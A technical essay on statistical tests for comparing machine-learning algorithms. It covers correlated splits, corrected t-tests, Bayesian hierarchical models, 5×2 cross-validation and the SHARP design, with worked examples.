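*Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a guide to the evaluma software, adapts TabArena's ratings but resamples contests within each dataset. In its example, going from one run to three on the same seven datasets shrinks the leading model's interval from 1151–2771 to 1217–1475. Every round of resampling includes all seven datasets, so these intervals can't show uncertainty about which datasets drive the ranking, although the guide says they do.

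Even 51 datasets aren't enough to separate the best models in TabArena. In the leaderboard version that covers every model, the top three are rated 1569, 1552 and 1532, with intervals of roughly 25 points on either side. The first model's 17-point lead over the second corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons. Erickson and colleagues also run a Friedman test, which extends the comparison of ranks to more than two models, followed by a test of every pair. The leading group always contains models that the tests can't tell apart, including at least one neural network and one decision-tree method.

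They also maintain TabArena-Lite, which takes less compute because it uses only one split of each dataset, and they report similar results from it. With the standard deviations and ρ assumed earlier, reducing 816 splits to 51 would raise the standard error of a mean gap only from 0.16 to 0.20 points.

### Noise within each dataset

Critics object that averaging hides how precisely each gap was measured. In the graph comparison, Amazon-Computers has 13,252 test examples and Cornell has 37, but the statistical test uses one number from each.

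The test remains valid, because noise in the individual means increases their spread and so widens the standard error, but it can lose efficiency. Equal weights are close to the best choice when the true gap varies a lot between datasets, because measuring the gap on one dataset very precisely then adds little. When noise within datasets dominates, as it does in the graph comparison, equal weights let the least precise measurements contribute most of the error in the average. Giving more weight to the precise datasets would reduce the noise, but the result would then mainly reflect how the algorithms compare on large datasets. Hierarchical models are a compromise that estimates the noise within datasets and the differences between them together.

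Another option is to carry the uncertainty forward. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates an interval for each model's rank on each task, then combines these into intervals for the whole leaderboard. In its simulations of single tasks, ordinary bootstrap intervals were narrower than the ones the paper recommends, but in most settings they contained the true rank less often than they were supposed to.

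### Too few datasets

The most practical objection to counting each dataset once is that the test has low power. With five datasets, a two-sided signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With six, it can do so only if all the gaps have the same sign. In the worked example, a test on six datasets with ten splits each would miss a true difference of 1 point more than half the time.

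Defenders of counting each dataset once reply that the lost power was illusory, because a test that counts sixty gaps detects more true differences but also reports a difference nearly half the time when there is none. Their reply is sound if the goal is to learn about new datasets. But it doesn't help a researcher in a field with only four suitable datasets, who will have to report the mean gap and the four individual gaps without a useful test.

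The opposite problem arises when there are many datasets. In *Time for a Change* (2016), Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, including Demšar, point out that no two classifiers are exactly equally accurate, so with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. They argue that machine learning should give up significance tests, and they prefer to calculate the probability that one classifier is better by a margin that matters, such as 1 point. Their criticism concerns p-values, not the choice of unit, so an analyst who accepts it can still average within datasets and report the mean gap with an interval, as Choi does.

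### Whether the datasets are a sample, and of what

Treating dataset means as independent observations assumes that the datasets resemble a random sample from some population, which benchmark datasets rarely do. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Among other exclusions, they dropped datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, artificial data or restrictive licenses, and tasks that require splitting by time. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but its intervals then describe, at best, how models would compare on other datasets that pass the same filters. A dataset for forecasting next month's sales would not pass, because the task requires splitting by time. The analyst can avoid the assumption by asking only how the models compare on the datasets at hand, which is a narrower question.

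Datasets can also be related to one another, and counting related datasets as independent overstates the evidence in the same way as counting fifty splits as fifty results. Among the datasets that Erickson and colleagues examined, 254 were alternative versions of others, including 118 generated from a set of physics equations and 62 from one family of artificial functions.

The earlier formula for effective sample size also applies with datasets in place of splits. If the gaps on every pair of datasets had a correlation of only 0.05, 51 datasets would count as about 15 independent ones. The actual correlation is unknown, and most pairs of datasets probably have much less in common than two splits do. Erickson and colleagues removed duplicates by name and then by hand, and kept only one dataset when several shared a source and a task.

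Related datasets matter more when a comparison uses few datasets. In the graph comparison, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin all come from the WebKB collection, and both Amazon graphs come from one earlier benchmark. Counting each source once would leave three observations, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.25. The paper presents its tests as supporting evidence under its own protocol and does not claim to have six independent benchmarks.

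Overlap can also make two benchmarks look more independent than they are. Lefebvre and colleagues confirmed their results on a second benchmark of 108 tables, 15 of which share a source with tables in the first. They warn readers not to count gains on those 15 as independent confirmation, though the other 93 do provide new evidence.

### A single dataset

The approach doesn't work for someone with only one dataset, because a single mean has no spread from which to estimate a standard error. A hospital choosing between two algorithms to train on its own patient records gains little from learning which one does better on average across 51 unrelated tables.

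Averages across datasets can also hide differences that matter on individual datasets. Benavoli and colleagues compare two related classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it, on 54 datasets with 100 gaps from each. They test each dataset separately, using a method that allows for the correlation between splits, and find a significant difference on 19 of them. If the classifiers were equally good everywhere, we would expect two or three such results by chance. One p-value for all 54 datasets would not show which 19 they were, or whether the same classifier was better on all of them. To find out, the analyst has to work with the gaps from each dataset, and therefore needs a value for ρ.

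## Keeping every split and widening the standard error

In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed setting ρ to the fraction of the data that goes into the test part. With this value, an analyst who has only one dataset can keep all fifty gaps and still attach a realistic standard error to their average. The spread of the gaps reflects only split noise, but by assuming a value for ρ, the analyst can calculate the sampling variance from that spread.

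### The corrected resampled t-test

The sample variance of the gaps, s², is (1 − ρ)σ² on average, so s²/(1 − ρ) estimates σ². The variance of the mean gap is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K. Putting the estimate of σ² into this expression gives:

estimated variance of the mean gap = s²(1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The ordinary t-test uses only the 1/K. If ρ equals the test fraction, then ρ/(1 − ρ) is the size of the test part divided by the size of the training part:

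corrected standard error = s√(1/K + test size/training size)

The training size here should include the validation examples, because tuning is part of the learning algorithm. With 600 examples for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, the ratio is 200/800, or 0.25. Dividing by 600 instead would amount to assuming that ρ is 0.25.

The corrected test divides the mean gap by this standard error and compares the result to a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the gaps are normally distributed and every pair has the assumed correlation, the test's false positive rate exactly equals the chosen significance level.

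Suppose an analyst trains on 90% of a dataset, tests on the other 10%, and does this fifty times. The mean gap is 0.025 in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test uses a standard error of 0.040/√50 = 0.0057, which gives t = 4.42 and a p-value below 0.0001. For the corrected test, the ratio of test size to training size is 1/9, so the standard error is 0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.0145. This gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091, which is not significant at the 5% level.

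The 1/9 term makes up 85% of the corrected variance, and running more splits doesn't reduce it. If the analyst ran thousands more splits and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, t would rise only to 1.88 and p would fall only to 0.06.

Nadeau and Bengio use the test fraction as the correlation between two gaps because the splits share test examples. If the trained models were the same in every split, the correlation would be exactly the test fraction, as calculated earlier. They therefore assume, in effect, that it matters how many examples an algorithm trains on but hardly matters which ones. That is plausible for a regression with six variables and thousands of examples, but less so for a nearest-neighbor classifier, whose prediction at any point depends on very few training examples.

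Analysts also apply the formula to repeated cross-validation, setting ρ to one divided by the number of folds. It fits less well there because the folds of one cross-validation share no test examples. If training examples had no influence, the corrected variance would be 2.1 times the true variance for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation, but only 1.1 times for ten repetitions.

### Whether another researcher would reach the same verdict

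Two researchers can run the same test on the same dataset, with the same two algorithms, and reach different conclusions because their random splits differ. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, defines replicability as the probability that they agree. If a fraction a of all possible sets of splits gives a significant result, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is never below 50%. For example, if 80% of the sets of splits give a significant result, replicability is 68%.

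Bouckaert measured replicability on datasets from four artificial sources. The algorithms perform equally well on one source and differ by progressively larger amounts on the other three. The last column of the table shows the source with the lowest average replicability.

| Results given to the test | Test | False positive rate | Two researchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Signed-rank | 14.8% | 67% |
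| One cross-validation | Signed-rank | 11.0% | 73% |
| Every gap from repeated cross-validation | Signed-rank | 55.2% | 81% |
| Sorted averages | Signed-rank | 4.1% | 90% |
| Sorted averages | t-test | 4.5% | 91% |

The sorted averages also come from repeated cross-validation. With ten repetitions of ten folds, the analyst sorts the ten gaps within each repetition, then averages the smallest gap from each repetition, the second-smallest from each, and so on, reducing a hundred gaps to ten averages. Their spread is similar to the spread within a single cross-validation, so the test counts the data as no more than ten results, but averaging removes much of the random variation from how the data were divided into folds.

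High replicability doesn't make a test trustworthy, since a test that always reported a difference would be perfectly replicable. Using every gap from repeated cross-validation gave more replicable results than using a single cross-validation, but the test still reported a difference more than half the time when the algorithms were equally good.

The result of the corrected t-test still depends partly on which splits are drawn. In the worked example, suppose a second researcher draws fifty new splits of the same dataset. The difference between the two researchers' mean gaps has a standard deviation of about 0.008. The second researcher needs a mean gap of about 0.029 for significance and has roughly a 30% chance of getting one. Running more splits would bring the two means closer together, which is a good reason to run them even though they add little to the precision of the estimate.

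Bouckaert also proposed correcting the degrees of freedom instead of the variance. An ordinary t-test on K gaps has K − 1 degrees of freedom (df), and its standard error is s/√(df + 1). Bouckaert's method calibrates the degrees of freedom by experiment. The analyst simulates many datasets on which two algorithms are equally good, tries different degrees of freedom in the test, and keeps the value that produces a false positive rate of 5%.

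If the gaps are normal and ρ is 0.1, the calibrated value for fifty 90/10 splits is about 9, so the fifty gaps count as roughly ten results. In the worked example, this gives t of about 2 and p of about 0.08, close to the corrected test's result. For some tests Bouckaert tried, no value worked. When calibration works, the analyst assumes that the simulated datasets behave like the real one instead of assuming a value for ρ.

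### From a p-value to a probability

A p-value of 0.091 is not the probability that the two algorithms are equally good, and it doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) criticize significance tests on both counts in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. They build on the Bayesian correlated t-test, which Corani and Benavoli published a year earlier for results from a single dataset.

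Like the corrected t-test, this test assumes that the gaps are normal with the same mean and standard deviation, and that every pair of gaps has the same correlation, which the analyst sets to one divided by the number of folds. It produces a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value of the true gap is given the data. If the analyst starts with no preference among values of the true gap, the posterior is a t distribution centered on the observed mean gap, with the corrected standard error as its scale.

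The analyst also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps too small to matter. Corani and colleagues suggest 1 point of accuracy in either direction, but acknowledge that no single choice is correct. In the worked example, there is an 85% probability that A is better by more than 1 point, a 14% probability that the algorithms are practically equivalent, and a 1% probability that B is better by more than 1 point.

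These numbers are more useful than "not significant" to someone choosing an algorithm, but they depend on ρ as heavily as the p-value does. If ρ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability that A is better by more than 1 point would fall from 85% to 76%.

### Joining the datasets in one model

The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues extends this approach to many datasets. Each dataset has its own true gap and its own spread between splits, so the gap on a small, noisy dataset is more uncertain than the gap on a large one. The true gaps come from a common distribution, whose center and width the model estimates along with the other parameters. That distribution is a Student t, which can have heavy tails, so one dataset with an unusual gap doesn't dominate the result.

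Because the datasets share a distribution, each one helps to estimate the others. In a simplified version of the model, the estimated gap on a dataset is:

w × (mean gap on this dataset) + (1 − w) × (mean gap over all datasets)

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + u²), where τ² is the variance of the true gaps between datasets and u² is the variance of the averaged gap on one dataset. The correlation ρ affects w through u². If u is large, the estimate moves far toward the overall mean, an effect called shrinkage. In the earlier graph comparison, shrinkage would move the noisy gap on Cornell much further than the one on Amazon-Computers.

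Corani and colleagues proved that shrinkage lowers the average squared error even when the gaps within a dataset are correlated. They then simulated algorithms whose true gaps were close to either 0.5 or 2 points and ran ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on each dataset. The mean gap on a dataset typically missed the true gap by 1.9 points. Shrinkage reduced the typical error to 1.3 points with five datasets and 1.1 points with fifty.

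That simulation suits shrinkage unusually well because the true gaps vary by less than the measurement noise. In the earlier example where τ and σ are both 1 point, ρ is 0.2 and each dataset has ten splits, shrinkage would reduce the average squared error by 22% and the typical error by only 12%.

The model predicts how the two algorithms will compare on the next, untested dataset. It takes 4,000 draws from the posterior, each of which is one plausible version of the common distribution. For each draw, it calculates the probability that the next true gap favors A by more than a point, favors B by more than a point, or falls between. The draw then counts toward whichever outcome is most probable. If more than 95% of the draws count toward the same outcome, the model reports that outcome as a win for A, a win for B, or practical equivalence. Having 95% of the draws count toward A therefore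 doesn't mean that A has a 95% chance of winning on the next dataset. For example, a draw in which equivalence has probability 0.67 and a win for A has probability 0.28 counts entirely toward equivalence.

Corani and colleagues compared this verdict with the signed-rank test on dataset means, using 500 simulations for each setting:

| True average gap (points) | Signed-rank test, 50 datasets | Hierarchical model, 50 datasets |
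|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports a difference in about 5% of simulations | Declares equivalence in about 70%, a difference in none |
| 0.5 | Reports a difference in about 25% | Declares equivalence in about 40%, a difference in none |
| 1.5 | More likely to detect the difference | Less likely to detect it |
| Above 2 | Similar power | Similar power |

The signed-rank test is supposed to detect any nonzero gap, including the 0.5-point gap in the second row. Corani and colleagues read that row as a failure of the test because they consider half a point too small to matter. The simulations also help the hierarchical model by drawing the true gaps from a distribution it can reproduce exactly.

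Most of the contrast in the table comes from the region of practical equivalence, which an analyst could also apply to the dataset means, so the comparison is weak evidence for keeping every split. Shrinkage is a stronger reason to keep them, because it requires an estimate of how noisy each dataset is, and the means alone don't provide one.

A wrong ρ matters less here than on a single dataset, because the spread of the means across datasets constrains the sum τ² + u². If the analyst sets ρ too low, the model underestimates u² and so overestimates τ². The uncertainty about the overall average gap then changes little, but the model shrinks the individual estimates too little and predicts too much variation between future datasets.

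### When the correction is exact

O'Connell and Speiser worked out when the test fraction is the right value for ρ. Their condition follows from the two formulas given earlier for random splits. Let n be the number of examples and q the test fraction. V and T are again the variances of an example's influence through testing and through training, and C is the covariance of the two influences. To first order, which means ignoring terms that shrink faster than 1/n:

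variance of one gap = V/(qn) + T/((1 − q)n)

covariance of two gaps = (V + T + 2C)/n

The correlation is the second expression divided by the first. Setting it equal to q cancels V and leaves:

2(1 − q)C = (2q − 1)T

Training sets that share examples make the gaps more alike than the test fraction allows for, and the correction is exact only if C offsets this by the right amount. For an 80/20 split, C must equal −0.375T, which requires examples that favor A when they are in the test part to favor B when they are in the training part. For a 50/50 split, C must be zero.

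There is no general reason to expect an algorithm to meet this condition, but in large samples it holds when the algorithm minimizes the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, as logistic regression does with log-loss. One extra training example then moves the fitted model by an amount proportional to 1/n but changes the expected loss by an amount proportional to only 1/n². As the dataset grows, T and C therefore approach zero, and so do both sides of the equation. For this to apply to a comparison, both algorithms must minimize the reported loss.

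The condition generally fails when the two losses differ. O'Connell and Speiser give the example of a logistic regression scored by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. T and C then remain, unless the fit that minimizes log-loss in a very large sample also minimizes the Brier score. Accuracy and ranking scores aren't smooth losses, so the argument doesn't cover them.

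The size and direction of the error depend on C. The next table assumes that there are fifty 80/20 splits, the gaps are normally distributed, and T is half of V.

| C | Actual ρ | Corrected standard error, relative to the true one | Calculated false positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2V | 0.34 | 71% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.27 | 84% | 10% |
| −0.19V | 0.20 | 100% | 5% |
| −0.3V | 0.16 | 113% | 3% |

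Even the worst of these rates is far below the uncorrected test's 59% when ρ is 0.2. Running more splits wouldn't improve them, because the number of splits doesn't affect the error in the estimated variance.

Most analysts train on more than half of the data, and the corrected standard error is then too small unless C is clearly negative. There is some reason to expect C to be positive for a single model's score. If the model predicts the average of its training values, an extreme value increases the error in both roles, because it has a large squared error in the test part and pulls the average away from the true mean in the training part. In this case the effect fades as the training set grows, because the average minimizes squared error. For a gap between two models, part of the effect may also cancel, since an outlier can hurt both. An analyst can't determine the sign of C from the fifty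 gaps, so one who reports accuracy should treat a corrected p-value of 0.04 as borderline.

The argument about minimizing the reported loss also does not cover two algorithms that converge to the same predictor as the dataset grows. Their scores on every test example converge too, so V approaches zero along with T and C. The first-order formulas then do not determine ρ, because every term in them vanishes. Two logistic regressions with slightly different light penalties would be an example, and such comparisons are common when researchers test a small modification.

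### When the average gap is not normal

So far we have assumed that the average gap is roughly normally distributed, so that the right standard error is enough for a valid test. He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, describe a case in which the right standard error isn't enough, however large the dataset.

Their case comes from randomized trials. Researchers divide the participants into folds, and a model trained on the other folds ranks the people in each fold by how much it predicts the treatment will help them. The researchers then take the difference in estimated treatment effect between the upper and lower halves of each ranking and average it over the folds. If the treatment helps everyone equally, no ranking is useful, and the one the model learns depends only on noise.

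Suppose there are two folds and the model uses only age, so it can rank either older or younger people first. If noise makes older people appear to benefit more in both folds, the model trained on each fold ranks older people first in the other, and both differences are positive. If noise makes older people appear to benefit more in one fold and younger people in the other, each model ranks people in the wrong order for the fold it is tested on, and both differences are negative. The average is therefore rarely close to zero. He and Yan prove that, for a least-squares model with one normally distributed variable, the distribution of the average has two peaks, one on each side of zero. With many folds, the distribution is skewed.

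They also calculate the exact correlation between folds, so we can check how accurate Nadeau and Bengio's corrected variance is. With two folds, the correction assumes a correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.41, so it overstates the variance by 27%. With five folds it overstates the variance by 18%. With eleven or more folds it understates the variance, by 36% at fifty folds.

Using the exact variance still doesn't give the test the right false positive rate. When He and Yan divided the average by its true standard deviation and compared the result with a normal distribution, the false positive rate of the 5% test ranged from 3.3% to 8.0%, depending on the number of folds. Their alternative, joint calibration, keeps the average but judges its significance against a simulated distribution instead of a normal one. The simulation jointly models the noise in choosing the rankings and the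 noise in evaluating them. With ten folds and a weak real signal, one version of this test detected the signal in 26% of simulated datasets, compared with 10% for the corrected t-test.

A model with many variables has many possible rankings instead of two, so the distribution is nearly normal. The correction then overstates the variance whenever there are more than two folds, by about 20% with ten folds.

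Most benchmark comparisons are very different from this case. That case concerns the folds of a single cross-validation, whereas the correction was designed for random splits. The closest benchmark equivalent would be a dataset whose labels nothing can predict, where every trained model reflects only noise and every true gap is zero. Once the signal is strong enough, training sets from the same dataset produce similar models and the distribution is normal again. But He and Yan also prove that when the signal is about as large as the noise in the fitted model, no method can reliably estimate the signal's strength from the data, even in a very large sample. So when both algorithms barely beat guessing on a dataset, an analyst can't be sure that the corrected t-test uses the right distribution.

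## Changing the splitting so that some results are independent

Ordinary repeated splits can't show how strongly their gaps are correlated, so the corrected t-test has to assume a value for ρ. Another option is to split the data so that some results share no examples. These results are independent, and the differences between them show how much a result would vary from one dataset to the next.

### Two statistics and three unknowns

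The gaps from random splits have three unknown parameters: the true average gap, the variance σ² of a single gap, and the correlation ρ between gaps. Fifty gaps give only two useful statistics, their mean and their sample variance. The mean estimates the true average gap. The sample variance estimates (1 − ρ)σ², so many pairs of σ² and ρ fit it equally well.

Suppose fifty gaps have a mean of 2 points and a sample variance of 3.2. Each row of the table fits these results:

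| ρ | Standard deviation of a single gap (points) | Standard error of the mean (points) | Mean divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.59 | 0.6 |

The evidence for a difference is overwhelming in the first row and negligible in the last, and nothing in the data favors one row over another. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that the mean and sample variance of normally distributed gaps contain all the information the gaps hold about the three unknowns, so a cleverer formula applied to the same fifty gaps wouldn't help.

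Repeated cross-validation has the same problem. The analyst can measure the spread both within and between repetitions, which gives one more statistic. But there is also one more unknown, because the correlation between two gaps depends on whether they come from the same repetition.

### The theorem of Bengio and Grandvalet

Eve and colleagues cite the proof in Bengio and Grandvalet's *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), which covers the losses on individual test examples. An estimator is unbiased if it is correct on average over all the datasets that could have been drawn. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator of the variance of the average error, when calculated from the errors of a single K-fold cross-validation, is unbiased under every distribution of the data.

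The main step of the proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose n examples are divided into folds of m examples each, and let eᵢ be the difference between the two models' losses on example i. Every eᵢ has the same mean μ and the same variance v. Two differences from the same fold have covariance ω, and two from different folds have covariance γ. The variance of the average of all n differences is then:

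(v + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ)/n

An estimator that is unbiased for every distribution can use only squares and products of the differences, because other terms would bring in other features of the distribution. By symmetry, we can reduce any such estimator to a weighted sum of three averages:

- the average of eᵢ², whose expected value is v + μ²
- the average of eᵢeⱼ for pairs in the same fold, whose expected value is ω + μ²
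- the average of eᵢeⱼ for pairs in different folds, whose expected value is γ + μ²

To match the variance for all values of v, ω and γ, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, so the expected value of the weighted sum is the variance plus μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0, so no choice of weights can meet both requirements.

The weighted sum equals the square of the average difference. A single cross-validation gives only one value of that average, so we can't tell how much of its square comes from a real difference between the algorithms and how much from chance.

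The theorem does not rule out estimators that are biased but still useful. The corrected t-test relies on one, and an estimator that is always 10% too large would be good enough for most analysts. The theorem also assumes that the data have already been split in a particular way. If an analyst had two independent results with mean μ, the expected value of their product would be exactly μ², and subtracting the product would remove the unwanted term.

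Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) use this idea in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*. They prove that an unbiased estimator of the variance exists if n, the number of examples in the dataset, is at least 2g + 2, where g is the number used for training. The dataset then has room for two separate groups, each with g examples for training and one for testing. With 1,000 examples, g can be at most 499, so even two-fold cross-validation, which trains on 500, doesn't meet the condition. It would need 1,002 examples, and an 80/20 split, which trains on 800, would need 1,602.

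The simplest design that meets this condition is to cut the dataset into separate pieces and run the whole comparison inside each one. Ten pieces of 100 examples give ten independent gaps, and an ordinary t-test on them is valid. But each model trains on fewer than 100 examples and is tested on a tiny set. Fuchs and colleagues call such a test severely underpowered, and the designs below are meant to use the data more efficiently.

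### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich's 5×2 test repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. In each repetition, the analyst divides the dataset at random into two halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other. Let xᵣ be the gap on the first half in repetition r, and yᵣ the gap on the second half. Each pair gives an estimate of the variance of a single gap:

sᵣ² = (xᵣ − yᵣ)²/2

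The test statistic is the first gap of the first repetition, divided by the square root of the average of the five variance estimates:

t = x₁/√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)

The analyst compares t with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, so a result is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.57 or below −2.57.

The test collects ten gaps but puts only one in the numerator. Dietterich chose this while investigating why the t-test on a single cross-validation sometimes gave very large ratios. In experiments with artificial data, the variance estimate was only slightly too small, but the mean of the gaps was occasionally far from the truth. The statistic became well behaved when he replaced the mean with the gap from one fold. The variance of a mean depends on the unknown correlations between gaps, whereas the variance of one gap is σ² whatever the correlations are.

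The denominator still depends on the assumption that the two gaps in a repetition are uncorrelated. On average, sᵣ² equals σ²(1 − ρ₁), where ρ₁ is their correlation. The two gaps' test parts don't overlap and neither do their training parts, so ρ₁ should be small. But it isn't exactly zero, because each half trains the models tested on the other half. With O'Connell and Speiser's influences, ρ₁ is approximately 2C/(V + T). If T is half of V and C is 0.2V, then ρ₁ is 0.27 and the denominator is about 14% too small.

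Dietterich acknowledges that other assumptions behind the test are also false. The five variance estimates come from the same dataset, so they are not independent. The numerator is not independent of the denominator either, because x₁ also appears in s₁². An unusually large x₁ therefore tends to enlarge the denominator too, which probably helps explain why the statistic was somewhat too conservative at the extremes in a check on 1,000 simulated values. Dietterich chose five repetitions by experiment. Using fewer or more raised the false positive rate, perhaps because the variance estimate was noisy with fewer repetitions and the dependence between the estimates mattered with more.

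The single gap in the numerator costs a lot of power. It tests the models on only half of the dataset, while the ten gaps together test them on all of it. Let ρ₂ be the correlation between gaps from different repetitions. The variance of the mean of all ten gaps is:

σ²(1 + ρ₁ + 8ρ₂)/10

If only shared test examples matter, ρ₁ is 0 and ρ₂ is 0.5, so this variance is half that of a single gap. Suppose the true difference is twice the standard deviation of a single gap. If we treat the numerator and denominator as independent, the 5×2 test detects the difference about 37% of the time. A test that used the mean of all ten gaps as its numerator, with an equally reliable estimate of that mean's standard error, would detect it about 62% of the time.

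The result also depends on which gap happens to come first. Suppose an analyst gets these gaps, in points:

| Repetition | Gap on the first half | Gap on the second half | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +1.0 | 2.42 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +2.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +3.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | 0.50 |

The variance estimates average 1.48, so t = 3.2/1.22 = 2.63 and p = 0.047. If the analyst had swapped the labels of the two halves in the first repetition, the numerator would be 1.0 and p would be 0.45.

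Alpaydin (1998) noticed this kind of arbitrariness and proposed an alternative in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. The F-test uses all ten gaps:

F = (x₁² + y₁² + ... + x₅² + y₅²)/(2(s₁² + ... + s₅²))

This is the average of the ten values of t² that come from putting each gap in the numerator in turn, so the order of the gaps no longer matters. The test compares F with an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, which again treats correlated gaps as independent. In the example, F is 2.78 and p is 0.14. But squaring the gaps removes their signs, so the numerator would be the same if five of the ten gaps favored the other algorithm.

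### Balanced halves

Random halves overlap by different amounts from one repetition to the next. Later designs fix the overlap. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, cut the dataset into eight equal blocks and combine them into halves in five prescribed ways:

| Repetition | Blocks in the first half | Blocks in the second half |
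|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 7 |

Any two halves from different repetitions share exactly two blocks, a quarter of the dataset. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite found that this design gives a less variable average than five random divisions. The benefit is probably small in larger datasets, because random divisions are already close to balanced. Halves from two random divisions of 1,000 examples share 250 examples on average, with a standard deviation of only about 8.

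Balancing does not make the repetitions independent, so the analyst still has to assume something about the correlations. Yang and colleagues prove that ρ₂ is less than (1 + ρ₁)/2 if only the test examples, the dataset's size and the overlap between training sets affect each result. Based on earlier experiments with many algorithms and datasets, they recommend assuming that ρ₁ is at most 0.5 and ρ₂ is between 0 and 0.5. They studied how often two classifiers disagree, but the formula for the variance of an average is the same for gaps. With these limits, the variance of the mean of ten gaps is at most 0.55σ². Assuming a range for the correlations is safer than assuming one exact value, as the corrected t-test does, but the range still comes from other datasets.

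### SHARP

Zeng and colleagues designed the Split-HAlf RePeated test, or SHARP, to estimate both the variance and the correlation from the data. In the 5×2 test, each half trains the models that are tested on the other. SHARP keeps the two halves completely separate:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Inside each half, run K-fold cross-validation with both algorithms on the same folds.
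3. Average the K gaps within each half, which gives one number per half.
4. Repeat the process J times with new random halves.

Zeng and colleagues mainly use five folds and sixty repetitions. With 1,000 examples, each half has 500, so each model trains on 400 and is scored on 100. Each algorithm trains 600 times in total. The analyst can also replace the cross-validation inside each half with a single random split, which takes less computation but makes each result noisier.

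Let xⱼ and yⱼ be the average gaps from the two halves in repetition j. No example affects both numbers, so they are independent as long as the examples are independent. If a dataset has several recordings from each patient, all of a patient's recordings must therefore go into the same half.

Average gaps from different repetitions are correlated, because any half shares about half of its examples with each half from another repetition. The halves are random, so the correlation is the same for every such pair. In this section, ρ is this correlation and σ² is the variance of the average gap from one half.

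The two numbers in a repetition, xⱼ and yⱼ, are independent and have the same mean, so (xⱼ − yⱼ)²/2 equals σ² on average, with no factor of 1 − ρ. Averaging this quantity over the repetitions gives an estimate of σ². The differences from separate repetitions are uncorrelated because the four covariances between two pairs cancel, so more repetitions make the estimate more precise.

To estimate ρ, the analyst takes the mean of the two numbers in each repetition, (xⱼ + yⱼ)/2. Each mean has variance σ²/2, and any two means have covariance ρσ², so their sample variance across repetitions equals σ²(1/2 − ρ) on average. Since σ² has already been estimated, the analyst can solve for ρ.

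The estimated difference between the algorithms is the average of all 2J numbers. Zeng and colleagues give its variance as:

variance of the overall average = σ²(1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Suppose the analyst runs sixty repetitions and the overall average gap is 2.8 points. Half the squared difference between the gaps on the two halves averages 4.0, and the sample variance of the sixty repetition means is 0.4. Then σ² is about 4.0 and 1/2 − ρ is about 0.1, so ρ is about 0.4. The variance of the overall average is 4.0 × (1/120 + 0.4 × 59/60) = 1.61, and the standard error is 1.27 points. The ratio of the average gap to its standard error is 2.2, which gives p = 0.03 with a normal distribution.

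This variance estimate simplifies to σ²/2 minus 59/60 of the sample variance of the repetition means, or 2.0 − 0.39 in the example. It is unbiased for every distribution of the data because it relies only on the independence of the two halves and the random way they were drawn. This is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem because the models train on less than half of the dataset, where Fuchs and colleagues' result applies.

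Zeng and colleagues considered several ways to estimate σ² and ρ and turn them into a test, and chose a score test because it controlled false positives best in their simulations. Its statistic is:

Z = overall average gap/√(variance of the overall average)

The variance comes from the formula above, with σ² and ρ set to the values that make the data most probable if the gaps are normally distributed and the true average gap is zero. Assuming a true average of zero makes the test more cautious when the observed average is large, because a large average then increases the estimated variance. The analyst compares Z with a normal distribution, so values beyond 1.96 in either direction are significant at the 5% level.

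Unlike the 5×2 t-test, SHARP puts the average of all the results in the numerator, which helps explain why it had much more power in those simulations.

### Training on half the data or less

The main objection to all these designs is that they compare the algorithms after training them on fewer examples. With 1,000 examples, an ordinary 80/20 split trains on 800, the 5×2 tests train on 500, and SHARP with five folds trains on 400. With ten folds, SHARP still trains on only 450.

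The smaller size matters when one algorithm gains more from extra data than the other. Suppose algorithm A's expected error is 18 + 800/m percent when it trains on m examples, and algorithm B's is 15 + 2,400/m percent.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.0% | 21.0% | A, by 1.0 point |
| 500 | 19.6% | 19.8% | A, by 0.2 points |
| 800 | 19.0% | 18.0% | B, by 1.0 point |
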